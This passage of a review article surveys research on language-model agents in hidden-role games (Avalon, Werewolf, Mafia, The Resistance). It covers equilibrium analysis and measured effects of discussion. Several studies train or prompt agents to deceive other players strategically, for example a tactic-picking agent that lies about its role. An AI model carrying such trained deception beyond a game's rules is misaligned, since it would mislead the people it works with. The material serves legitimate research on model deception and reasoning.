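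*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach. Before speaking, its agent fills in a worksheet of questions, such as which players it suspects and how it could cast doubt on them without accusing them directly. A language model writes the worksheet and improves it over many rounds of self-play. The agent also chooses its moves partly at random, because votes can expose Merlin too. A Merlin who rejects every team with an evil player and approves every other team is easy to spot. In 30 six-player games, each with one human and five Strategist agents, the agents won about as often as the humans, and their moves revealed less to observers. Thirty games are too few to rule out a sizable difference in win rate in either direction.

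A more recent experiment suggests that newer models can keep Merlin hidden, though this may have a drawback. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games in which GPT-5.1 played every role. In the prompt, Ellawela told Merlin to guide the team subtly without revealing that he knew who was evil, and limited each statement to one or two sentences.

Ellawela reports that the Assassin's accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning the model did, from 67% at low effort to 75% at medium and 100% at high. Each figure comes from only three or four guesses. In a larger set of 60 low-effort games with five to ten players, the Assassin guessed correctly five times in 25, as calculated from the published percentages. Random guessing among the good players would have produced about six correct guesses, so the Assassin did no better than chance. By contrast, GPT-3.5's Assassin in AvalonBench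 was right two times in three.

Merlin can also stay hidden by saying nothing useful. Evil won 40 of those 60 games, 35 of them through failed missions. No games were played without discussion, so we can't tell whether Merlin's hints helped. The games with more players also included extra roles, and evil won all ten eight-player games for no clear reason, so the totals are hard to compare with AvalonBench.

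Evil players also passed early missions to gain trust more often at higher reasoning effort. They did so in nine of 12 games at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 five-player games at low effort elsewhere in the study. When evil players do this, good players have less early evidence from missions and depend more on what other players say.

In another of Ellawela's results, agents described a player called Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had been good and never after games in which he had been evil. They wrote these descriptions after the game had revealed everyone's role, so the pattern could come from hindsight rather than from Bob giving away his role during play.

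### Reading roles from the conversation

Dialogue can give away other roles besides Merlin's. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) tested how well models could identify players' roles, including Merlin's, from the chat in six-player games. One question was "Who do you think is Merlin?"

Identifying the evil players remains difficult even for models trained to detect deception. *AVCORP* (2026) tested such models on 20 six-player games, asking them at the end of each game who the evil players were. With the simpler of two prompts, models trained on worked examples named exactly the right pair in 3.1 games on average, and models trained by reinforcement learning in 3.4. Picking two of the six players at random would be right in about 1.3 games. The scores are low partly because the prompt didn't say how many names to give, and only 2 to 12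 of the 20 answers in each test named exactly two players.

Some systems treat conversation as weak evidence and combine it with the record of moves. *CSP4SDG* (2025) turns players' claims into "soft constraints," which make some role assignments more or less likely without ruling any out, and uses them alongside team proposals, votes and mission results.

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built an agent called GRAIL on a similar principle, in response to language models' failures at simple deduction. For example, if two of five players are evil, and Alice and Bob's mission and Carol and Dave's mission both fail, then each pair must include one evil player, so Eve is good. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out.

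GRAIL uses a separate statistical model for such deductions, trained on the moves from more than 100,000 games without dialogue. A language model reads the chat and only labels each player as looking more evil, less evil or the same as before. GRAIL uses that label to adjust the player's starting probability of being evil from 50%, by a small amount early in the game and a larger amount later.

This design let Rahimirad and colleagues test GRAIL without letting it use the players' words as evidence. GRAIL still won 75% of its games as the good side, even with a small language model. When it did use their words, it won more often, and against other agents it reached confident and accurate beliefs by the third mission instead of the fourth or fifth. Because the players kept talking in both versions, the test measures what one side gains by listening but not any effect of speaking.

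In 30 games, three agents and one human played the good side against two human evil players. The good side won 67% of the 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of the 15 games with agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Listening mattered more than in games against agents, as the gap between GRAIL's beliefs with and without language was wider. The humans were also harder to identify overall.

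Rahimirad and colleagues left Merlin out of all these games to study how agents detect deception, so GRAIL's good players could share their suspicions without having to protect a hidden informant. They note that playing Merlin would require an agent to reason about what others will infer from its words, as ReCon attempts to do.

Even without Merlin, open discussion could hurt the good side. When Rahimirad and colleagues ran an ordinary language-model agent on Llama 3.1, it won less often with the largest version of the model than with the middle-sized one. In the chat logs, good players gave in to evil players' requests as simple as "I should be in the party."

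## One Night Ultimate Werewolf: what discussion changes in theory

The Avalon experiments show what particular models did when they could talk. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* uses game theory to work out what discussion would do among players who reason perfectly, in a three-player version of One Night Ultimate Werewolf that is small enough to solve by hand. It then builds a language-model agent for the five-player game.

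### The three-player game

Two players start as Werewolves and one as the Robber. At night the Werewolves see each other, so they know that the third player is the Robber. The Robber may then secretly swap cards with one of them. If it does, it becomes a Werewolf, and that player unknowingly becomes the Robber.

In the morning each player casts one vote, and anyone with at least two votes is eliminated. The village wins if that player's final card is a Werewolf, and the Werewolves win if it is the Robber. The analysis counts the game as a draw if each player receives one vote. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

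A player who started as a Werewolf therefore can't be sure which team it is on when it votes. Only the Robber knows where all the cards are. Below, "the Robber" and "the Werewolves" mean the players who started with those cards.

The goal of the analysis is to find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs. In such an equilibrium, each player does as well as it can, given its beliefs and what the others will do. Its beliefs follow the rules of probability, based on what it has seen and the strategies in use. A game can have many such equilibria, and some may be implausible as predictions.

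### The result without discussion

In the silent equilibrium, the Robber tosses a coin to decide which Werewolf to swap with and later votes for that player. The two Werewolves vote for each other.

Suppose the Robber swaps cards with player 1. Player 1 now holds the Robber card, while player 2 and the original Robber are Werewolves. Both of them vote for player 1, so the Werewolves win. The original Robber and player 2 get 1 each, and player 1 gets −1. If the Robber swaps with player 2 instead, the payoffs for players 1 and 2 are reversed. The original Robber wins every time, for an expected payoff of 1, and each original Werewolf wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.

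To confirm that this is an equilibrium, we have to check that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The Robber already gets the highest possible payoff. Player 1 faces two equally likely cases:

- If the Robber took player 1's card, both other players vote for player 1, who loses either way.
- If the Robber took player 2's card, player 1 wins by voting for player 2. Voting for the Robber would produce a split and a payoff of 0.

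Voting for player 2 is therefore worth 0 on average and voting for the Robber −1/2. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

The Robber is safe because each Werewolf fears it has lost its card. If the Werewolves were sure no swap had happened, they could both vote for the Robber and win.

### The result with discussion

Now the Robber can speak before the vote. The researchers model only what the Werewolves believe afterwards, not what the Robber says. Both Werewolves assign probability *α* to the Robber having left the cards alone, *β* to a swap with player 1 and *γ* to a swap with player 2.

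In the equilibria they find, each Werewolf votes for the Robber with probability

*q* = (*β* + *γ* − *α*) / 2*α*

and otherwise for the other Werewolf. A Robber that swapped votes for the player whose card it took. A Robber that did not swap votes for player 1 with probability

*p* = (*α*² + *β*² − *γ*²) / 2*α*²

and otherwise for player 2. When *β* and *γ* are equal, *p* is one half.

The Robber wins if the Werewolves vote for each other, which has probability (1 − *q*)², and loses if both vote for the Robber, which has probability *q*². If exactly one of them does, the Robber wins half the time and draws the rest. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 − *q* − *q*². Because the three beliefs add up to 1, this is the same as

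1 + 1/(2*α*) − 1/(4*α*²).

The table gives the results when *β* and *γ* are equal.

| Belief that no swap happened (*α*) | Chance that a Werewolf votes for the Robber (*q*) | Robber's payoff | Payoff each Werewolf expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 0.69 | −0.28 |
| 0.30 | 67% | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 100% | −1 | 0.25 |

The formulas work only for *α* between 1/4 and 1/2, because *q* would otherwise fall outside the range 0 to 1. The paper's appendix also limits how far *β* and *γ* can differ, to keep *p* a valid probability. The equal values used here satisfy that limit.

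Oddly, the Werewolves vote for the Robber less often when *α*, their confidence that it never swapped, is higher. This is because a player randomizes its vote only when both options are equally good. A higher *α* makes voting for the Robber more attractive to player 1, so to keep the options equal, player 2 must be less likely to cast the second vote needed against the Robber.

In these equilibria, the Robber's payoff with discussion is at most 1, the same as without it, and can be much lower. The researchers conclude that the Robber should try to persuade the Werewolves that there is a 50% chance it left the cards alone, whether or not it did.

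### Other equilibria with the same beliefs

The theorems prove that these equilibria exist but don't rule out others. When *α* = 0.4 and *β* = *γ* = 0.3, player 1 should vote for the Robber if it expects player 2 to do so more than 25% of the time, and for player 2 if it expects less than 25%. So there are also equilibria in which both Werewolves always vote for the Robber and in which neither ever does. The Robber's payoff is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, compared with 0.69 in the table.

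The outcome therefore depends on what the Werewolves expect of each other as well as on beliefs about the swap, although the paper describes payoffs as depending on beliefs alone. Both Werewolves would prefer the equilibrium in which they vote for the Robber, where each expects a payoff of 0.4. Player 1 could propose this equilibrium aloud, but in the paper's model only the Robber's speech has any effect.

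The silent game has more than one equilibrium too. A Robber that leaves the cards alone 30% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin, produces a belief of *α* = 0.3. If the Werewolves then vote as in the table, the Robber's payoff is −0.11. It can't gain by changing what it does at night, because with those votes its payoff is the same whether or not it swaps. The paper's proof doesn't cover such cases because it varies both Werewolves' votes together, while an equilibrium only requires that neither gains by changing its vote alone. The theorems therefore show how much the Robber can lose when the Werewolves hold the wrong beliefs, but they don't prove that talking hurts the Robber.

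The results also depend on how the game scores a split vote. In the paper's rules, nobody is out after a split and the Werewolves win, but the proofs count it as a draw. Under the written rule, the silent equilibrium still holds, although a Werewolf would no longer lose anything by voting for the Robber. The equilibria with mixed votes are less likely to hold, because a split would be a win for a Robber that had swapped and a loss for one that had not, so the Robber would always do better to swap. The Werewolves would then have no reason to believe that it had left the cards alone.

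### Why players can always ignore talk

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why talk that doesn't directly affect payoffs need not change how a game is played. If listeners ignore what a speaker says, the speaker may as well say anything, and if the speaker's words are unrelated to what they know, listeners are right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it always exists. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the general result that every equilibrium of a game remains an equilibrium when players can also send such messages. The Robber's coin toss and the Werewolves' votes for each other are therefore still an equilibrium with a discussion phase.

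Whether talk can also be informative depends on what the speaker wants. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and Sally, an applicant, knows how able she is. If she wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

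The Robber is in much the same position as the second Sally. Whether or not it swapped, it wants the Werewolves to believe there is a 50% chance that it didn't. If some phrase reliably produced that belief, the Robber would use it every time, and the phrase would carry no information.

According to Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 4*, from an MIT game theory course, a speaker whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth must do equally well from every message it ever sends. Listeners' beliefs after the various messages must also average out to what they believed beforehand. In the table's equilibria, a higher *α* is always better for the Robber, so every message it sends must produce the same *α*, equal to the real rate at which it doesn't swap. To make perfectly rational Werewolves believe in a 50% chance of no swap, the Robber would have to not swap half the time. It could still hint at which player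 it had swapped with, since its payoff doesn't depend on that.

The theorem on discussion takes the Werewolves' beliefs as given and doesn't explain how a Robber's statement could have produced them. That may be a reasonable simplification if players are less than perfectly rational. Farrell and Rabin observe that people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes research on credulity, in which listeners trust a message too much despite knowing what the speaker stands to gain. If language-model agents are credulous, a persuasive Robber could change *α* in ways that the theory rules out.

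The theorem also assumes that both Werewolves form the same beliefs. In a real discussion, player 1 might believe the Robber while player 2 doesn't, and neither might know what the other thinks. The formulas for *q* and *p* don't cover that case. It could easily arise with language models, which may react differently to the same statement, especially if different models play the two Werewolves.

Discussion can be far more useful when players hold private facts that they can combine. Carminati and colleagues give an example in which two good players and one bad player vote to elect a winner, and the good side wins if it elects a good player. If both good players hold identical cards, talking doesn't help because the bad player can make the same claims, so the good side wins at most two thirds of the time. But if one good card is marked A and the other B, each good player can announce its letter.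 If the bad player claims one of those letters, the player who announced the other must be good. If it claims neither, it reveals that it is bad. The good side then always wins, even though the letters have no other role in the game.

In the three-player game, only the Robber has private information about the swap, so nobody else can confirm or contradict the Robber's story. In the five-player game, more roles have private information, so players have more claims to compare. The game uses eight cards: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker who swaps two other players' cards, and an Insomniac who checks their own card at the end of the night. Three of the eight cards stay out of play.

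In a sample game from *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, player 1 started as the Robber and took player 4's Werewolf card. The Seer had looked at player 4's card before the swap and announced that player 4 was the Werewolf, which was no longer true. Player 1 first claimed to be the Seer, then admitted to swapping cards with player 4. This admission leaked player 1's new role, but only to listeners who knew what player 4's card had been. Player 5 correctly concluded that player 1 must now be the Werewolf. Player 5 still voted for someone else, but two other players voted for player 1 and the village won.

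### An agent that picks a tactic before it speaks

The researchers concluded from their analysis that agents should learn to control what others believe. On each discussion turn, their agent first uses a language model to write down guesses about everyone's role. A separate, much smaller program then chooses one of six tactics: evidence, accusation or defense, each in an honest or a deceptive form. "Honest" means consistent with what the speaker knows or believes. Finally, the language model writes a statement that follows the chosen tactic.

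To train the program that chooses tactics, the researchers had GPT-4 play 120 five-player games, producing 1,800 discussion turns. They converted each player's view of the discussion and its guesses about roles into a list of 1,536 numbers. The program learned to estimate from those numbers how well each tactic would turn out. It trained only on the recorded games, with a method that keeps estimates low for tactics that rarely appear in them. Every choice by a winning player counted as a success, even if it had contributed nothing to the win.

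GPT-4 used deceptive tactics in about 75% of its turns as a Werewolf, 2% as a Villager and 23% as the Robber, who may have become a Werewolf overnight. It rarely chose to defend anyone.

The trained agent could be better at hiding its role. In one published comparison, it started as the Robber, took a Werewolf card from player 4, claimed to be the Seer and said player 2 was innocent. In the same position, an agent without the tactic step announced that it had swapped with player 4, which revealed whose card it now held.

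In another comparison, the trained agent was the Seer and raised a false suspicion about player 2 instead of reporting what it had seen. The case for this concealment is doubtful, although the researchers approve of it. The Werewolves have no second night in which to kill the Seer, and the village has only one vote in which to use the Seer's information. The Seer never made a deceptive accusation in GPT-4's training games, so those games provided no direct evidence that this would work.

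### How well the agent played

The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, with 30 games per setting. For the three-player game, the researchers measured how far the agents were from an equilibrium instead of how often they won. They used NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the others kept theirs. A score of zero means the agents are at an equilibrium, because no player could gain by switching.

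Ordinary agents were further from equilibrium, and so had higher scores, with discussion than without it. Choosing a tactic lowered the score, and it fell further when a trained program chose the tactic than when the language model did. But a low score doesn't mean that the agents had found the equilibria in the theorems. Agents based on Gemini had lower scores than those based on GPT-4 because both Werewolves more often voted for the Robber, which left the Robber no way to improve its result. That resembles the equilibrium in which the Robber always loses.

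In the five-player game, the researchers put one agent in seat 3 and gave it a random role. The agents in the other seats guessed roles but did not choose tactics. The agent in seat 3 always ran on Gemini, and the table shows how often it won.

| Agent in seat 3 | Other players use Gemini | Other players use GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then acts (ReAct) | 40% | 30% |
| Also writes down guesses about roles | 40% | 32% |
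| Guesses roles, random tactic | 37% | 32% |
| Guesses roles, model picks the tactic | 62% | 37% |
| Guesses roles, trained program picks the tactic | 70% | 50% |

When the other players were Gemini, a gap as large as the one between 40% and 70% would occur by chance in about one in 50 experiments. When they were GPT-4, a gap as large as the one between 30% and 50% would occur by chance in about one in nine. Choosing tactics at random didn't help, so any benefit comes from choosing them well. Whether the training was necessary is less clear, because the trained program led a model that picked its own tactic by 8 points in one setting and 13 in the other, and either lead could easily be luck.

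The trained agent didn't win by attracting less suspicion. Five players cast five votes, so the average player receives one. Among Gemini players, the trained agent received 1.10 votes per game, the same as when the model picked the tactic. Among GPT-4 players, it received 1.87, slightly more than the simplest agent's 1.73.

In further games with fixed roles and night actions, the trained agent improved results more for the village than for the Werewolves. The reverse was true in the later *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which ran 500 five-player games on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, drawing each player at random from a pool of agents. Agents with the trained choice of tactic won 47.4% of their games as Werewolves, compared with 40.0% for the simplest agents, but only 54.2% on the village side, compared with 56.1%.

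## Werewolf and The Resistance: discussion, private reasoning and silence compared

Agents may do better with a discussion phase because they hear something useful, or only because they get an extra turn to think. O'Gara could not separate these explanations in his *Hoodwinked* games. He and colleagues did so with SOCIALGYM by playing the same deals of Werewolf with discussion, in silence, and with a private reasoning turn in place of each statement. They also compared discussion with silence in The Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin and the Assassin.

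### How the experiment works

SOCIALGYM began as a tournament among ten models. Three are from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and seven are open Gemma and Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In two-team games, one model fills every seat on one side and another fills every seat on the other. Each pair of models plays each game six times, three times with each assignment of sides. The 45 pairs play 270 games of Werewolf and 270 of The Resistance. In Werewolf, each model plays the village in 27 games and the werewolves in another 27.

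For the silent condition, the researchers replayed the same deals but removed discussion from both the play and the rules. They could do this with only four of SOCIALGYM's ten group games with free conversation, because talking is a move in the other six.

This version of Werewolf has six players, made up of two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. The Witch has two single-use potions, one that saves the night's victim and one that kills a player. Every living player speaks once a day before the vote. Roles stay hidden when players die, so the village doesn't find out whether it has executed a werewolf.

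The first vote matters even more than in the seven-player game. If the first victim dies, a wrong vote loses the game at once. If the Witch saves the victim, a wrong vote loses it after the next killing, unless the Witch happens to poison a werewolf.

These were the results:

| | With discussion | Private reasoning | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf: werewolves win, all models | 56% | 69% | 73% |
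| Werewolf: village wins when GPT-5-mini plays it | 96% | 22% | 30% |
| The Resistance: spies win, all models | 59% | not tested | 70% |

Discussion helped the majority side in both games. By the same rough check used for *Hoodwinked*, chance alone would produce the 17-point gap in Werewolf less than once in 10,000 experiments and the 11-point gap in The Resistance about once in 130.

### The Seer's report

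Silence most hurt the players who had no private information. In silent games, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time. The other village players' accuracy fell from 53% with discussion to 40% without it, close to the 41% expected from random voting. On the first day of a silent game, an ordinary villager knows only who died, if anyone did, and so has no basis for voting better than chance.

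We can estimate roughly how much the Seer's information helps. With all six players alive, a Seer who inspects someone at random finds a werewolf 40% of the time and can then vote for that player. Otherwise the Seer has cleared one player, and two of the remaining four are werewolves, so a guess is right half the time. A competent Seer's first vote is therefore correct in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of games. If the Seer said whom to vote for and everybody complied, the whole village's vote would also be correct 70% of the time.

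Discussion got the other village players only part of the way there. One reason may be that Seers often don't report their inspections. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, which uses the same version of Werewolf, Seers run by a small Qwen model announced an inspection in only 35% of their speeches before the researchers trained the model on game outcomes. Another is that villagers may not believe a true report, as in Costa and Vicente's sample game of Mafia.

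Silence protects the Seer from exposure and from rival claims, but the village lost far more games without discussion. Hiding the Seer helps little in this six-player game, because a village that votes wrongly on the first day rarely gets to use what the Seer learns on the second night.

Discussion can also help players coordinate, even when nobody has secret information to share. In SOCIALGYM's game Dead Last, which has no hidden teams, three finalists share a prize only if they all propose the same split. They agreed in 40% of finals with discussion and 2% without it. Better coordination may also explain some of the village's gain in Werewolf, since four players who suspect different people can easily lose the vote to two werewolves who vote together. But coordination alone wouldn't raise the share of votes cast against werewolves, so the rise in the other players' accuracy from 40% to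 53% has to come from better information or better reasoning.

### Could it be the extra thinking?

Most of the ten models do not reason privately before they answer. He and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode off and prompted every model to reply with only a short structured action. Silencing these models therefore also removes their main chance to write out their reasoning before a vote.

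Private reasoning turns let the agents think through the game without talking to each other. The werewolves won 69% of games with these turns, compared with 73% in silence and 56% with discussion. This suggests that the chance to think aloud was not the main reason discussion helped the village.

Private reasoning recovered four of the 17 points. If it had no real effect, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in three. With 270 games per condition, the average win rates alone can't rule out a benefit of zero, or one as large as 11 or 12 points.

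The results for GPT-5-mini are much clearer. Its villages won 26 of 27 games with discussion, eight in silence and six with private reasoning. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model that reasons before every reply in all three conditions, so it had the least need for an extra turn to think. Its villages must have done worse without discussion because they lacked each other's statements.

The control supports only a narrow conclusion, however. On the first day of a silent game, three of the four village players have almost no evidence to reason about, and more thinking cannot supply it. Private reasoning might help more in a game with a rich public record, such as The Resistance, but He and colleagues tested it only in Werewolf. The werewolves also received the private turns and may have used them to vote better, which would hide some of the benefit to the village.

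### Why silence matters less in The Resistance

The Resistance has three loyal players and two spies. It follows Avalon's rules for teams and missions, except that the spies win if the players reject five proposed teams in a row. Every player normally speaks once before each proposal.

Even without discussion, players in The Resistance see who proposed each team, who approved it and how each mission went. He and colleagues say this is why silence helped the spies less than it helped the werewolves.

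This record can replace some discussion. Suppose Ruth is loyal and goes on the first mission with Karl, and the mission fails. Before the mission, Ruth had six possible pairs of spies to consider. Now she knows, without being told, that Karl is a spy, which leaves three pairs. If she could talk, she would accuse Karl, but Karl would accuse her in return. The other loyal players already knew from the fail card that at least one of the two was a spy, so the exchange may tell them nothing new. In Werewolf, by contrast, a Seer's inspection leaves no public trace.

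Other work on Avalon also suggests that the public record is informative. DeepRole, a program by Serrino and colleagues that doesn't use language, won 60% of the 80 games it played with four humans, who could chat freely. A human in the same seat won 48%, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 30.

*CSP4SDG* separates hard facts, such as the number of fail cards, from players' claims, suspicions, proposals and votes in 21 six-player games between humans. From an ordinary Servant's viewpoint, random guessing would get each player's exact role right a third of the time. In games where the good players didn't lie about their roles, a program that used only hard facts was right 53% of the time. Adding the other evidence raised this to 65%, so hard facts supplied more than half of the improvement over guessing.

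Language-model agents are much worse at using this record than DeepRole. In the SOCIALGYM tournament, where the agents could talk, loyal leaders run by the three OpenAI models proposed a team containing a spy 43% to 53% of the time, and those run by most of the open models did so around 80% of the time. He and colleagues compare these rates with 79%, the rate for a team drawn at random from all five players. A loyal leader can do better than that by picking itself, since it is not a spy. If it always did so and filled the other places at random, it would include a spy in 50% of two-player teams and 83% of three-player teams, or about 65% overall, given the mix of team sizes that the 79% implies. Several models did worse than this, so they were not making full use of even their own role.

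GPT-5-mini's loyal players voted for 96% of the teams without a spy, but also for 73% of the teams with one. Qwen2.5-3B rejected most teams, approving only 7% of those without a spy and 22% of those with one. Five rejections in a row lose the game for the loyal players, which probably explains why the spies won all 60 games in which Qwen2.5-3B played both sides.

The effect may therefore be smaller in The Resistance because silence leaves players with more evidence than it does in Werewolf, and because many of these models make little use of evidence from any source. The effect of silence was 17 points in Werewolf and 11 in The Resistance, but a six-point difference could also be due to chance, judging by a rough check that ignores the matched deals.

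### Which models gain from talk

The average effect in Werewolf doesn't show the large differences between models. The table gives the vote accuracy of each model's villages in the tournament games, all of which included discussion. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Village's model | Random voting | First day | Second day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 73% | 86% | 77% |
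| GPT-4o | 41% | 72% | 85% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma3-27B | 41% | 60% | 74% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 59% | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 40% | 55% | 62% | 59% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 42% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 45% | 14% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 20% | 5% | 16% |

These figures include the Seer's votes, so a village can beat random voting a little without any discussion. For example, one Seer at 60% and three other players at 40% would average 45%. The six strongest models are well above 45%, and the four smallest are at or below it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o reached 73% and 72% on the first day, about what a village would get by following a competent Seer.

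He et al. attribute the stronger models' improvement on the second day to the inspections and votes that have accumulated by then. That is plausible, but a village that gets its first vote wrong seldom survives to cast a second, so the second-day votes come largely from villages that were already doing well. The second-day figures for the smallest models are also based on only 19 to 25 votes per model.

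Qwen3-1.7B did much worse than random voting. This may be partly because votes for dead players count as wrong, and the model may also have believed the werewolves. But it also made a more basic mistake when it played the werewolves, casting 36% of its votes for its own partner even though its prompt identified that partner. GPT-5-mini never voted for its partner. A village of agents like Qwen3-1.7B can't be expected to benefit from even a clear report by the Seer.

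Discussion thus widens the gap between strong and weak models. He and colleagues rate the models on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate against that player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In Werewolf with discussion, the best and worst models were 725 points apart, which means the best would win about 98% of games between them. In silence, the gap was 232 points, which means the best would win about 79%. Luck alone would spread ten equally good models over about 140 points in a tournament of this size, so the true gap in silence may be smaller than 232. Some of that gap is real, because the models finished in nearly the same order as on the leaderboard.

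GPT-5-mini's results fit this pattern. Its villages won 30% of their silent games, only slightly more than the 27% average for all models, so nearly all of their advantage depended on discussion. Because one model filled all four village seats, the experiment can't show whether GPT-5-mini's agents were better at explaining what they knew or at judging what they heard. A village with one GPT-5-mini agent among weaker speakers might gain much less from discussion.

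### Stronger opponents and other prompts

How much a village gains from discussion also depends on which model plays the werewolves. GPT-5-mini's villages won 96% of their games against other models' werewolves, but only 63% in self-play, where GPT-5-mini also played the werewolves. Its werewolves won 89% of their games against the other nine models, but only 37% in self-play.

He and colleagues did not test silence in self-play. If GPT-5-mini's villages still won about 30% of silent self-play games, discussion would add 33 points to their win rate, half the 66 points it added in the tournament. A village facing equally capable werewolves would then still gain from talking, but less than the tournament result suggests.

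All ten models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Among them, stronger models gained more from discussion as villagers. In self-play with discussion, the werewolves won 37% of games with GPT-5-mini, 40% with GPT-4o and between 50% and 90% with the other eight models. This suggests that discussion favors the villagers more as models improve, at least up to the level of GPT-5-mini. But stronger models also deceive better, and the experiment does not show whether deception or the ability to use discussion as a villager improves faster beyond this range.

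The agents also all used one fixed prompt per game, and the balance between the sides is sensitive to its wording. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini's werewolves a strategy guide that the model had written after ten practice games, the werewolves' win rate in self-play rose from 37% to 67%.

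## Mafia in large groups: how the form of discussion matters

The Werewolf and Resistance games above had five or six players, and the researchers only switched discussion on or off. Huang and Xiao analyzed 7,416 games of Mafia among 8 to 100 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. In some games the agents made their statements simultaneously, in others they spoke in turn, and in others they voted without discussion.

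The basic game is Werewolf without the Seer, the Doctor or any other special role. Statements can be up to 80 words, the town has to remove someone every day, and the mafia win only once they outnumber the citizens. Without a Seer, the town has no inspections to report, so anything it gains from discussion must come from role leaks.

After each game, every agent saw all the roles and rewrote its private strategy notes so that it could learn from experience. It received these notes in the next game, along with a new role. Huang and Xiao call each game in a series a generation, and most series ran for 60 games. They ran two or three separate series for most group sizes, and matched the role assignments between groups that talked in different ways.

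### How well a town can do by voting blind

To judge these groups, we need to know how well a town would do if it learned nothing. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that a town without a detective has no better strategy than removing a random player each day.

To pick that player, everyone announces a number at the same time. The town divides the total by the number of living players and uses the remainder to choose whom to eliminate. With 16 players and a total of 131, the remainder is 3, which corresponds to player 4 (a remainder of 0 corresponds to player 1). The result is random as long as at least one citizen chooses a number at random. The announcements have to be simultaneous because a mafia member who went last could choose a number that would eliminate a citizen.

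A cleverer strategy wouldn't help the citizens, because the mafia could follow it too. If the mafia behave exactly like citizens during the day, the town can't tell them apart and still removes a random player. The proof assumes that the mafia can imitate citizens perfectly, so a town of language models can beat this baseline if its mafia members can't.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, calculated how often the mafia win when every elimination is random. If *n* players are alive and *m* of them are mafia, the mafia's chance of winning is

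*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

The two terms cover days when the town removes a citizen and days when it removes a mafia member. Each day and night together remove two players. The mafia's chance of winning is 0 when no mafia member is left and 1 when the mafia outnumber the citizens.

In a game with four players, one of them mafia, random elimination removes the mafia member on the first day one time in four. Otherwise the mafia member kills a citizen that night, which leaves one player on each side, and the next elimination is equally likely to remove either. The mafia therefore win 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5% of games. With 16 players and three mafia, the same calculation gives them 57.6%.

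A small mafia can have an even chance of winning against a much larger group. For the group sizes that Huang and Xiao used, this happens when the number of mafia is about 0.65 times the square root of the number of players, which gives about 2.6 mafia among 16 players but only about 6.5 among 100.

### The tilt

A group's win rate is a poor measure of how well it votes, because it also depends on the group's size and the number of mafia. Huang and Xiao instead look at each elimination and ask how much likelier than chance it was to hit a mafia member. They call their measure the tilt, written *θ*. If *q* is the probability that the town removes a mafia member, then

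log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = log(*m*/(*n* − *m*)) + *θ*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a hit, and the first term on the right is their value under blind voting. A tilt of zero means the town does as well as chance, a positive tilt means it finds the mafia faster, and a negative tilt means it removes citizens more often than chance.

With three mafia among 16 players, the probability of a hit by chance is 3/16, or 18.75%, which is odds of 3 to 13 (about 0.231). A tilt of +0.5 multiplies the odds by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. This raises them to 0.380, and the probability of a hit to 0.380/1.380, or about 27.6%.

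That is a modest edge on any one day, but a town that kept it throughout the game would win about 67% of the time instead of 42%. The same edge helps more in larger groups because they hold more votes before the game ends.

### Simultaneous statements, speaking in turn and silence

Huang and Xiao compared the three forms of play in nine group compositions, from 8 players with two mafia to 46 players with five. In all nine, towns whose members wrote their statements simultaneously voted better than silent towns, by 0.35 to 1.05 in tilt. In the largest group, towns with simultaneous statements won 70% of games, while silent towns won 29%. By Migdał's formula, a town voting blindly would have won 44%.

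Most of this benefit disappeared when agents spoke in turn, even though they made just as many statements. Towns that spoke in turn did clearly worse than towns with simultaneous statements in seven of the nine compositions, and clearly better than silent towns in only three. With 16 players, a town would have had even odds against 3.7 mafia if its members made their statements simultaneously, but against only 2.2 if they spoke in turn, slightly below the 2.6 for blind voting.

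The benefit of talking doesn't seem to come from the extra chance to think. A private planning turn in place of the statement did not improve votes in either series Huang and Xiao tested. This is similar to what He and colleagues found for private reasoning in six-player Werewolf.

A software fault made some agents lose part of their memory in 549 games. Simultaneous statements still beat silence in all nine compositions when those games are excluded.

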